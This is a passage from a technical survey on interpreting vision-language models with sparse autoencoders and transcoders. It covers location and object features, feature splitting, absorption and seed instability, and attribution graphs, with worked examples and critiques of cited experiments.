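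The fourth way is to find features that changed when developers trained a language model on images. Naghashyar and colleagues calculate the cosine of the angle between each feature's decoder direction in the text SAE and its direction in the version adapted to LLaVA-MORE. For example, a direction that changed from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6, which means it turned by 53°. They keep the quarter of features whose directions turned the most.

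Some features would fall in that quarter even if image training had changed nothing. The adapted SAE was also trained on different text, short questions about photographs, and this alone could rotate its features. Adapting the same SAE to the original Llama's activations on the same questions would show how much of the rotation comes from the text.

### From a feature to a map

Running the sparse autoencoder's encoder on each image token and arranging a feature's activations in the image grid shows where the feature is active. In LLaVA-1.5, token $i$ is in row ⌊$i$/24⌋ and column $i$ mod 24, counting tokens, rows and columns from 0. Token 300 is in row 12 and column 12, so it covers pixels 168 to 181 in both directions. These are coordinates in the preprocessed image, so finding the patch in the original photograph requires undoing the padding or cropping. In InternVL, each tile and the thumbnail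 need their own grid.

One can then measure the IoU between the active patches and the object's outline, as Kang and colleagues did for attention maps. A feature with a low IoU can still be useful, since a feature for ears should cover only a small part of the cat.

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) use such regions to label features automatically in one layer of LLaVA-NeXT. A map of these regions shows what each token contains, whereas an attention map shows only that a head reads the token. It is still a map of tokens, though, and a high-norm token on the wall can contain information about the whole image.

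For features at text tokens, Naghashyar and colleagues overlay on the image the attention of the heads that seem to drive the feature. Giving a language model these overlays as well as the images raised the F1 score of its feature descriptions by about 0.2 in early results. The overlays have all the problems of attention maps, so they are better for suggesting a label than for confirming one.

### Removing and adding a feature

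There are two common ways to remove a feature, and they don't do the same thing. The first subtracts what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The second removes everything in the activation that lies along the feature's direction $d$, which has length 1:

$$x' = x - f_j\,d \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

Removing "cat" from (2, 2) gives (0.92, 0.56) with the first method and (0.32, −0.24) with the second. The second method removes more because the activation extends 2.8 along the "cat" direction, while the encoder's bias of −1 lowers the feature's value to 1.8. The second method also changes tokens on which the feature is inactive, so some of the damage may come from losing other features.

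The experimenter can instead steer a feature by setting it to a chosen value and observing how the answer changes. Passing the decoder's output to the rest of the model introduces reconstruction error, which may change the answer by itself. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* avoids this by keeping the original activation and adding a vector built from the features. Both tests need controls, ideally other features that are equally active on the same images.

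Many features fail these tests. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that only 10 to 15% of neurons and features were steerable. SAE directions may also not be the best ones for steering. In *Through the LENS* (2026), steering image tokens at layer 8 of LLaVA scored 0.227 with directions from a vision-language SAE and 1.307 with a method that moves activations towards the centre of a cluster.

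Features that work alone can also interfere with each other. Zhou (2026) reports in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision–Language Models* that changing one set of task-related features could improve reasoning slightly, but changing two sets together lowered accuracy, even when the total change was no larger. Features meant for the same circuit should therefore be tested together.

### Features for what an object is

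There is good evidence that SAEs find features for what an image shows and that changing these features can change the model's answer. Pach and colleagues put their SAE between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B and set one feature to a chosen value at every image token. As they raised the pencil feature, the model wrote more and more about pencils, even though it was given a plain white image and asked for a love poem. When they lowered the knife feature on a photograph of a cutting board, the model's description no longer mentioned the knives but still included the board and the strawberries. The second result is more convincing because the change was specific to the knives.

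They also measured the effect across many features. For each one, they set the feature to 100, asked the model to describe an image in one word, and used CLIP to compare that word with the images that most activate the feature.

| Input | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet images, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

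For comparison, a random class name scores 0.185 and the correct one scores 0.283. The gain from steering is about half of the range between these scores. The paper describes it as about 22% of the range, but that figure is the gain relative to the unsteered score, so the effect is stronger than the paper's wording suggests. The features tested were the first in a Matryoshka dictionary, which are the broadest, so rarer features may not work as well.

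Rajaram and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a vector that changes the model's output and then rebuilding it from SAE features. To make the vector, they averaged the image tokens for photographs of one ImageNet class and subtracted the average for another class. They then added it to every image token of a new photograph. When they added a "pizza" vector to a picture of hay bales on a farm, the model described a picnic. A combination of about 20 SAE features had nearly the same effect as the original vector, and fewer than 100 were enough to approximate it closely.

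The combination can give features negative weights, which an SAE never does when it encodes an image. The result therefore shows that the dictionary contains the right directions, but not that the SAE would use those 20 features to represent a pizza. The researchers did check that the features with positive weights fire on images of the target class and that those with negative weights fire on images of the original class.

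Their human raters found the SAE features only slightly easier to interpret than the model's neurons. This result is much less favourable to SAEs than Pach and colleagues' scores for CLIP, although the models and measures differ. The raters also assessed whether features had the same meaning for images and text, and judged that more of them did in later layers, based on 25 features per layer.

In *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, Shu and Li train joint SAEs on LLaVA's image and text activations and find pairs of features for concepts such as food and animals. They report that early-layer pairs are necessary for linking images to meaning, while later pairs are increasingly sufficient to steer the output. Part of this pattern may arise only because sufficiency tests favor late components.

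None of these results concerns location. Pach and colleagues set the feature at all the image tokens, Rajaram and colleagues averaged over the tokens, and food and animals are categories, not locations. Activating the cat feature only on tokens at the right end of the bed, then asking the model for a bounding box, would test whether it also uses the feature's position. *NeuronEye* (2026) describes how to make such local changes by choosing groups of features that suit the question and activating them within selected patches.

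### Features for where it is

The evidence for location features comes mainly from Naghashyar and colleagues, and it is weaker. They started with the features that had turned the most and were active on image questions, then kept those that fired more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind" than on questions in general. To exclude features that respond only to those words, they replaced the question with a neutral prompt, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image", and kept the features that still fired. But that prompt still asks about positions, so a feature for spatial language could easily pass.

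They then removed each feature's direction at the text tokens and tested the model on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a set of images paired with statements about where things are. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the features whose removal reduced accuracy the most.

| Relation | Layer | VSR | General yes/no questions | Random feature removed, VSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
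| above | 7 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| across from | 11 | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| below | 9 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| at the right side of | 14 | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| left of | 12 | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| beside | 18 | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The losses are large for a single direction, although some of the test sets are small. The "across from" set has 94 examples, so its loss is about 12 answers. Each test set also consists of examples that strongly activate the feature, while a random feature is probably inactive on most of them, which makes the control too easy to beat.

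A more serious problem is that these features may represent word meanings. If the statement is "The cat is above the bed", deleting the meaning of "above" from the text tokens will make the model fail however well it has located the cat. The selection doesn't rule this out, because the researchers trained these SAEs only on text tokens and measured each feature's "visual energy" there too. They defined visual energy as the feature's average squared activation on image questions, with no comparison to plain text. A helpful test would be to remove the same directions while the model answers spatial questions without an image. If accuracy fell just as much, the features would be linguistic rather than visual.

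Naghashyar and colleagues also looked for the heads that drive these features. They used attribution patching, measuring the feature's strength and corrupting the input by replacing every image token with an average embedding. Heads 1 and 18 of layer 13 ranked near the top for both "in front of" and "at the back of", and high-ranking heads attended to relevant parts of the image. Computing the estimate from the clean input and from the corrupted input gave similar rankings, which is some evidence that saturation did not distort them.

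But replacing every image token removes information about both what the objects are and where they are, so these heads may carry either kind. Their estimated effects also come from gradients, and the researchers didn't check them by patching. Patching the two heads between photographs that differ only in whether the cat is in front of the chair or behind it would test whether the heads carry position and whether the gradient estimates are accurate.

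## Feature splitting and other faults of sparse autoencoder features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. The features depend on the dictionary's size, the sparsity penalty, the training data and the random starting weights, as well as on the model. A grounding circuit built from these features depends on the same factors, so something the model uses may be missing from the circuit only because the SAE has no feature for it.

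### When one feature becomes several

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has two or more narrower features in place of one feature from a smaller dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) with identifying it. In one SAE for the text model Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with capital "L". That split is harmless because anyone inspecting the two features can see what they share.

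Splitting does more damage when a researcher keeps only the features whose average effect exceeds a cut-off. Suppose a small dictionary has one "dog" feature, and zeroing it lowers the logit of "dog" by 1.2. A larger dictionary for the same model has four "dog" features instead, one for each quarter of the image. If dogs appear equally often in each quarter, zeroing any one of these features lowers the logit by 1.2 in a quarter of the photographs and has no effect in the rest, so its average effect is 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the single feature but drops all four narrower ones, and the circuit found with the larger dictionary seems to contain nothing about dogs.

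*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests this kind of dilution as one possible reason fewer features passed its thresholds in Llama-3.1-8B. Scoring each photograph separately would recover the four features here, since each reaches 1.2 when it is active. This wouldn't help if a large dog covered all four quarters and each feature contributed 0.3.

The better solution is to group features before applying the cut-off. Chanin and colleagues detect splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that can use only the k most useful features. If each of the four features fires on a different quarter of the dogs and on nothing else, the probe's best F1 score is 0.40 with one feature, 0.67 with two, 0.86 with three and 1 with all four. A clear rise with each added feature suggests that the features belong together. The experimenter can then zero the whole group and apply the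 cut-off to their combined effect. The experimenter must also test random groups of the same size as a control, because any large enough group will pass the cut-off.

### Does the split reflect how the model codes position?

Some vision encoders do have features for position. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on four encoders that add a learned position vector to each patch at the input. They found that about 20 of the 3,840 features in each dictionary respond to a row or column of the image. In their main model, most of these features respond to a band of one or two rows or columns, and together the bands cover the grid in order.

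The encoders also use these features. Moving the features' activations between patches without changing the image lowered ImageNet classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Zeroing only the row features made a patch's row much harder to recover but barely affected recovery of its column.

Encoders that use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer, have no position-specific features. LLaVA-1.5's encoder, which Mannes and colleagues didn't test, adds position vectors instead. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses rotations, so any position-specific features found there would be more suspect.

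Even where position is real, "dog in the top left" might not be a unit of the model. The encoder may represent "dog" and "top left" separately, while the SAE merges them because one active feature costs less than two. An experiment can separate these possibilities:

1. **Move the dog.** Paste the same dog into different places on the same background. The active feature should change with the position. If it changes with the breed or the background instead, the label is wrong.
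2. **Swap the features.** With the dog in the top left, subtract the top-left feature's contribution at the dog's tokens and add the bottom-right feature at the same strength. Then ask the model to name the animal and write its bounding box. If the model still names a dog but the box moves, the difference between the two features carries position information that the model uses.
3. **Repeat with cats.** Subtract the bottom-right dog feature's direction from the top-left one's, and do the same for cats. If the two differences are nearly the same vector, position is probably coded separately from the object, and the combined feature is a product of the dictionary.

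If neither the name nor the box changes in the second step, the split doesn't affect these answers. The model may still encode position, because it could get the location from other features or from the order of the image tokens.

### General features with holes

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A general feature seems to represent a concept but fails to fire on some instances of it, because a more specific feature fires instead.

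When one concept implies another, the sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to leave the more general feature inactive on examples of the more specific concept. Suppose the direction for "animal" is (1, 0) and the direction for whatever distinguishes cats from other animals is (0, 1), so a cat's activation is (1, 1). An SAE could represent the cat with two features, each active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it could use a single "cat" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41, which gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of 1.41λ. This lower-penalty solution leaves the "animal" feature inactive on cats, though it still fires on dogs and horses.

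Chanin and colleagues first showed this with synthetic data. They trained an SAE on sums of four known directions, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one direction (the specific one) could occur only with another (the general one), the feature for the general direction stopped firing when both were present, and the feature for the specific direction combined the two.

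The researchers then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature looks like a detector for words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature is about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first feature is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Once they removed the "starts with S" component from it, zeroing it had no significant effect.

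In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. "A is for Absorption" reports this in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. The SAEs were trained on text models and tested on a spelling task. Visual categories also form hierarchies, so absorption probably occurs with images too, but the study doesn't show how often.

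Absorption can make a concept look unused in a grounding circuit. If the "cat" feature has absorbed "animal", zeroing the "animal" feature on a photograph of a cat has no effect, even if the model's output depends on representing the cat as an animal. The "animal" feature's activation map would also be blank over the cat.

**Nested dictionaries**, as in a Matryoshka SAE, discourage feature absorption. If the smallest dictionary has room for "animal" but not for "cat", the "animal" feature has to fire on cats for that dictionary to reconstruct them well. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report that this design reduces absorption in text models but makes reconstruction slightly worse. The design doesn't prevent absorption between two features that first appear in the same dictionary.

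A linear probe is a simple way to check whether a feature misses tokens it should detect. The probe learns one direction from labelled examples, without a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues tested published Gemma SAEs and found none with single features that detected first letters as well as the probes did. In the cat example, a researcher could train an "animal" probe, collect the tokens that it detects but the "animal" feature misses, and find which features active on those tokens point partly along the probe's direction. Those features should be included in the group that gets zeroed.

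### Holes and fragments within one object

Images add another problem, because one object covers many tokens. An ordinary SAE's training loss treats each token separately, so shuffling all the patches of an image would leave the loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour one feature that covers a whole object over several that each cover scattered pieces of it.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, propose an SAE with two parts. The first predicts what a patch shares with its neighbours, and the second encodes what is left. Extra loss terms reward agreement between neighbours in the first part and contrast in the second.

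They tested it on DINOv2 with photographs of labelled scenes. For each labelled class, they took the best single feature and divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe. The average ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4% for TopK SAEs, so even the improved features scored well below the probe.

The new SAE reconstructs the activations less well, mainly in details that change quickly from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this loss is acceptable because concepts mostly extend over regions. The loss could be more serious for grounding, because a bounding box depends on the object's edges and a small object may cover only one or two patches.

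In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) add two penalties to SAE training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They divide each image into regions by combining the model's attention between patches with the distance between them. One penalty discourages a feature from being active in several regions, and the other encourages the patches in a region to share a few features. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance.

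This measure favours their method because the same procedure produces the regions used for training and for scoring. Comparing the features with outlines drawn by people would be a fairer test.

The penalty on activity in several regions could also cause splitting. It squares a feature's total activity across regions. Suppose a photograph has two dogs of the same size, each in its own region. One "dog" feature with activity 1 in each region gives a penalty of (1 + 1)² = 4, while two position-specific features give 1² + 1² = 2, so splitting the feature lowers the penalty. The penalty would also discourage features like the row and column bands that Mannes and colleagues found, which cross many objects. A researcher looking for location features should compare this SAE with an ordinary one before drawing conclusions from their absence.

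### No standard set, even with the same data

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that choosing the right dictionary size cannot solve feature splitting, because no size makes every feature a basic unit. When they added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed information. They also found that features in large SAEs can often be broken down further. For example, an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE broke a feature for Einstein down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

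The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed, pairing the features whose directions were most alike. Many features had no close counterpart in the other SAE.

Two features can have similar directions but fire on different parts of the image, so removing them can have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares the effects of removing each feature in a matched pair. A pair passes if the two removals change the vision encoder's output similarly, meaning that the squared distance between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change.

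Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched feature pairs per setting. A match is strong if the cosine similarity between the two features is above 0.7 for both their encoder rows and their decoder directions.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with a strong match (%) | 20 | 52 | 79 |
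| Pairs that pass (%) | 12 | 41 | 70 |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs (%) | 8 | 33 | 57.5 |

No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second SAE had random directions. The matching therefore finds real counterparts, but the share of features with a counterpart varies too much to assume that any given feature has one.

Feature splitting explains few of the failures. If the other SAE had split a feature, a combination of that SAE's features should reproduce the effect of removing the original. Li tried sums of up to eight features, and in the third setting the number of passing pairs rose only from 1,790 to 1,795. A weighted combination of all the features raised it to 1,852.

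Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, and the settings with the most active features per token did worst, so larger training sets or sparser codes might give more stable features. Li also studied vision encoders without a language model attached.

**Repeating the training with several seeds** is the obvious response, and Li gives a cheap way to screen the matches. It compares what the two features add at the layer where they act, without running the later layers:

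$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

$c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how much the features fire on the same tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c$ = 0.95, $\rho$ = 0.90 and $r$ = 1, the error is 0.29, so the pair fails at a cut-off of 0.25 even though the directions are very close. This rule wrongly predicted the result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

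For a grounding circuit, the final test should use the vision-language model's answer instead of the encoder's output. Features without a counterpart under another seed aren't necessarily useless. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Li, found that groups of directions can recur across seeds even when single features don't, which is another reason to test features in groups.

### What the dictionary leaves out

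**Reconstruction error** can contain the information that a grounding study is looking for. When Mannes and colleagues zeroed the row and column features in their main model, a probe's accuracy at recovering a patch's exact position fell from 99.7% to 22.9%. When they added back the part of the activation that the SAE had not reconstructed, accuracy rose to between 57% and 93% across the four encoders, so much of the position information was outside the SAE's dictionary. To test whether this also happens in a vision-language model, an experimenter could photograph the same cat at each end of the bed and patch only the reconstruction error from one image to the other. If the predicted box moves, a circuit made only of features would be incomplete.

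A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still be poor. Mencattini and colleagues point out that, when the number of active features is fixed, features that mix concepts can reconstruct the activations better than features that separate them.

**Dead features** never fire on the data, so they take up space in the dictionary without representing anything. If 60% of a dictionary with 65,536 features is dead, only about 26,000 are usable, so comparing it with a smaller dictionary by nominal size would be misleading. Liao and colleagues use a standard remedy, an extra loss term that makes features that have never been active help with the reconstruction. A feature that never fires on photographs of animals might fire on charts, so researchers should check it on varied images before calling it dead.

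**Features that fire for only one modality** may be real, if the model uses different directions for a picture of something and the word for it. *Same Concept, Different Directions* argues that forcing both modalities to share activations assumes their directions already agree, so it trains a separate SAE for each modality and pairs the features afterwards.

The other possibility is that the training data had too few text tokens for the SAE to learn what image and text tokens have in common. Retraining on a more balanced mixture would help test this. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports some overlap between image and text features in LLaVA-1.5, but describes this evidence as preliminary.

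Single-modality features are worth keeping in a circuit. If one feature fires on a cat's image tokens and another on the word "cat", grounding may consist of the connection between them.

**Features from untrained models** can also look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text models with random weights, and the features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained models. This is possible because similar inputs still produce similar activations in a random network. A feature from an untrained vision encoder could fire on orange fur only because orange patches resemble one another. Training an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights therefore gives a baseline for any claim that features reflect what the model has learned.

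As a different control, Olson and colleagues compared SAE features with random directions in the trained DINOv2 encoder. They counted how many responded to at least 99% of the ImageNet classes in a broader category, such as whales. Out of 491,520 in each group, 479 SAE features and 6 random directions did. This is good evidence that the SAE finds better directions than chance, but it doesn't test whether those directions depend on the encoder's training.

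### Changing two sets of features together

Even features that pass all these checks may not work together as parts of a circuit. Zhou tested this at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B, using an SAE trained on synthetic images of coloured shapes. The questions covered seven tasks, including counting, comparing and completing a pattern of tiles.

Zhou selected a "pattern" set of features that were more active on one type of task than on others, and a "global" set that were more active on reasoning questions than on plain captioning. The experiment multiplied the activations of the chosen features at the image tokens by a scale $s$, where $h$ is the original activation, $z_j$ the strength of feature $j$ and $d_j$ its direction:

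$$h' = h + \sum_{j} (s - 1)\, z_j\, d_j$$

The value of $s$ was 2 for the pattern set. For the union of both sets, Zhou chose 0.5 so that the total change had almost the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of answers that changed, which Zhou calls output drift. In every row, the feature sets come from the synthetic images.

| Questions | Pattern set: accuracy | Pattern set: answers changed (%) | Union: accuracy | Union: answers changed (%) |
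|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | +0.22 | 10.4 | −2.33 | 14.4 |
| NLVR2 (pairs of photographs) | +2.54 | 4.8 | −6.29 | 6.7 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | +1.37 | 11.5 | −4.53 | 14.2 |
| SNLI-VE (does the image support a sentence?) | −0.33 | 5.4 | −3.18 | 11.3 |
| CLEVR (rendered objects) | +1.53 | 21.5 | −2.68 | 22.4 |

Changing the union also lowered accuracy on the synthetic questions in InternVL3.5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3n. In InternVL3.5, changing the pattern set alone also lowered accuracy. In Qwen3-VL, setting the pattern set to zero changed 57% of the answers and setting the union to zero changed 77%, so the model seems to depend on these features.

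Zhou concludes that the two sets interfere with each other. Their average contributions point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.33, so adding them cancels useful information and the later layers then amplify noise.

The experiment doesn't establish this because, by the formula, $s$ = 2 doubles the pattern features while $s$ = 0.5 halves the features in the union. If both sets help the model answer, halving them should lower accuracy even without interference. Setting $s$ to 1.5 would be a much better test of whether the sets can be combined, because it would strengthen the union features by exactly as much as 0.5 weakens them.

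The explanation also has a problem. If the two contributions cancel, their sum is shorter, so adding it should change the activation less.

The drift in answers also isn't specific to the selected features. When Zhou shuffled the feature sets as a control, the union condition changed 14.7% of the answers, the same as with the real union on the same data, although accuracy fell by only 0.67 points instead of 1.67.

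In a separate test at layer 10, a scale of 1 lowered accuracy by 16 points, although under the formula it should change nothing. The code may have replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and reconstruction error could then explain some of the drop. Alternatively, the scale may be defined differently from the one in the formula. Running the model at $s$ = 1 in layer 21 would show whether the main results have the same problem.

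## Tracing connections between features with transcoders

Suppose one SAE has a "fur" feature that fires on the cat's image tokens in layer 12, and another has a "cat" feature that fires at the answer position in layer 25. Even if both features pass every check in the previous section, it is still unclear whether the first helps activate the second. The model might recognize the cat by its ears instead. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that not every active feature affects the output, and that a behaviour often depends on features in many layers. A circuit therefore needs edges that measure how much each feature contributes to later ones.

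### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) adds such edges between SAE features, which requires at least one SAE per layer. Each feature's weight is the change in the model's performance from setting that feature to zero, counting every path to the output. Each edge's weight measures the direct effect of one feature on another. Marks and colleagues estimate both weights with gradients instead of ablating every feature, as Hanna and colleagues explain.

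The edges are hard to estimate because the path between two SAE features usually crosses an MLP layer, whose response to one feature depends on the others. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(fur + whiskers − 1.5) and both features have a strength of 1, so the neuron outputs 0.5. The gradient with respect to "fur" is 1, so the estimated drop in output from removing "fur" is 1, but the actual drop is 0.5.

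### Replacing the MLP layers

Transcoders avoid this problem. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) applied them to text models. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but the encoder reads an MLP layer's input $x$, and the decoder uses the feature activations $f$ to predict that layer's output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each transcoder feature reads the MLP's input along one fixed direction and writes to the MLP's output along another. Because these features replace the neurons, the only nonlinear step left in the layer is the one that switches each feature on or off. An edge ends just before that step, at the feature's pre-activation, where the contributions of earlier features add up.

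A per-layer transcoder approximates a single MLP layer. If the model keeps the same information active over several layers, each transcoder may have its own copy of the feature, and the graph then contains many near-duplicates. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one.

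This makes the graph smaller but the transcoder much larger. A model with 34 layers, such as Gemma 3 4B, would need 595 decoder matrices instead of 34. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 16-layer text model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and they still list the compute required as a limitation.

### Building an attribution graph

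An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output for one prompt. For the bedroom photograph and the question "What is on the bed?", the steps are:

1. **Run the original model.** Save every MLP output, attention weight and normalization divisor.
2. **Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder.** Add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as an error node, which keeps every later activation at its true value.
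3. **Freeze attention and normalization.** Hold the attention weights and divisors at their saved values. Attention then adds up value vectors in fixed proportions, so each feature's effect on a later pre-activation is linear.
4. **Compute the edges.** Do this for every pair of active features, and for the edges from the input tokens and error nodes and to the output logits.
5. **Prune.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, whether directly or through other features.
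6. **Group.** Combine features that play the same role into one node, called a supernode, and add up their edges.

The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector (the direction in which it writes), and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector (the direction in which it reads). The Jacobian matrix $J$ carries a change from the source's layer and token to the target's, through attention heads and the residual stream. The product $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight, which acts like a connection between the two features although the model has no single parameter for it.

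Suppose the "fur" feature has an activation of 2.0 at one of the cat's image tokens, and the target is the "cat" feature at the last text token. The features are at different tokens, so only attention can connect them. If one head does so with an attention weight of 0.6, and its value and output matrices pass on half of what "fur" writes in the direction that "cat" reads, the virtual weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The edge is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, or 40% of the target's pre-activation of 1.5. The full list of edges into "cat", leaving out constant terms, might be:

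| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fur" at an image token | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Animal" at an image token | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| "Furniture" at the word "bed" | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Error node in layer 9 | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.5 |

The 40% is easy to misread because the same calculation gives "animal" 93% and "furniture" −53%. Dividing instead by the sum of the edges' absolute values, 3.1, gives "fur" 19%. This measure is safer when positive and negative edges nearly cancel.

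### How much to prune and what the errors hide

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. For one prompt that asks a text model to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to 236 nodes with a threshold of 0.95 and to 55 with their default of 0.8. The completeness score, which measures how well the remaining graph accounts for the inputs to its important nodes, falls from 0.87 to 0.70.

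The researchers group features by hand because no automatic method they tried worked for every case. Grouping partly solves feature splitting, since four position-specific "dog" features become one node. It also requires judgement, so two people could draw different circuits from the same graph.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. If errors supply a fifth of the input at each of three steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the influence can be traced back to the image. In the 18-layer text model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the replacement score, which is higher for more complete explanations, was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer ones, each with ten million features. The errors could hide the part that matters most for grounding. Mannes and colleagues found that much of the information about a patch's position was in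 what their SAEs failed to reconstruct, and a transcoder might miss it too.

The frozen model with error nodes reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the error nodes correct the transcoders' mistakes. It may still respond differently from the original model to a perturbation. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over later layers. The connections in an attribution graph are therefore hypotheses to test in the original model.

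### Mars, Earth and a sixth finger

Yang and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, with one transcoder per layer and 48 active features per token. They trained the transcoders on text, captioned photographs and questions about images, which took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. These transcoders explained more of the variance than transcoders trained on text alone. The researchers suggest that visual features make the model's representations easier to explain. But they tested each version on its own kind of data instead of on the same tokens, and image tokens may be easier to reconstruct.

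Tracing a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one GPU. Interpreting the features in a graph of 1,000 takes about 20 GPU hours, and people then read the examples that most activate each feature, label it and group similar ones. For features at image tokens, they use attention rollout maps, which sometimes miss the relevant region.

For a photograph of a sea otter, the researchers added 30 more otter photographs to the examples and found the features much easier to label. But in that set, a feature for wet fur would also look like an otter feature. Adding photographs of wet dogs would help distinguish the two.

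Yang and colleagues gave the model a photograph of Mars and the words "This is the planet". In the graph, a general planet feature feeds into more specific ones, which lead to a feature that combines the planet's appearance with the word "Mars". Features for rockets and space shuttles also activate, although the photograph contains neither. The researchers then suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and switched on Earth features found in the graph of another photograph. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth.

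When the model is given an image of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", it answers 5. The graph has a direct path from the image to features that combine the look of a hand with the number five, and from those features to the answer. The logit for "6" is no higher than the logits for unrelated digits. The researchers found no feature for six objects, although they had found one for groups of three in another graph. They suspect that the vision encoder doesn't pass on the count.

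The path from "hand" to "five" is a plausible explanation for the answer, but the lack of a feature for six in the graph is weak evidence that the encoder failed to pass on the count. A graph shows only active features that survive pruning. The transcoders might have no feature for six, or the count might be in the error nodes. A more direct test would be to photograph the same hands with five and six fingers visible and train a probe on the image tokens to distinguish the two cases. If the probe succeeds, the encoder passes on the difference and the language model fails to use it.

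Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and judged the results by inspection. The change from Mars to Earth therefore shows that the features control the answer in the replacement model. The paper reports no success rate over many images and no comparison with suppressing other, equally active features. Repeating the patch in the original Gemma 3 on a few hundred pairs of photographs would give much stronger evidence. Tracing a question about location would also help, since these two cases involve only identifying or counting things.

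### Transcoders and SAEs on the same model

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs for every layer of the same model, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. Both reconstruct the MLP outputs about equally well. Averaged over the layers, the transcoders leave 4.9% of the variance unexplained and the SAEs 4.8%.

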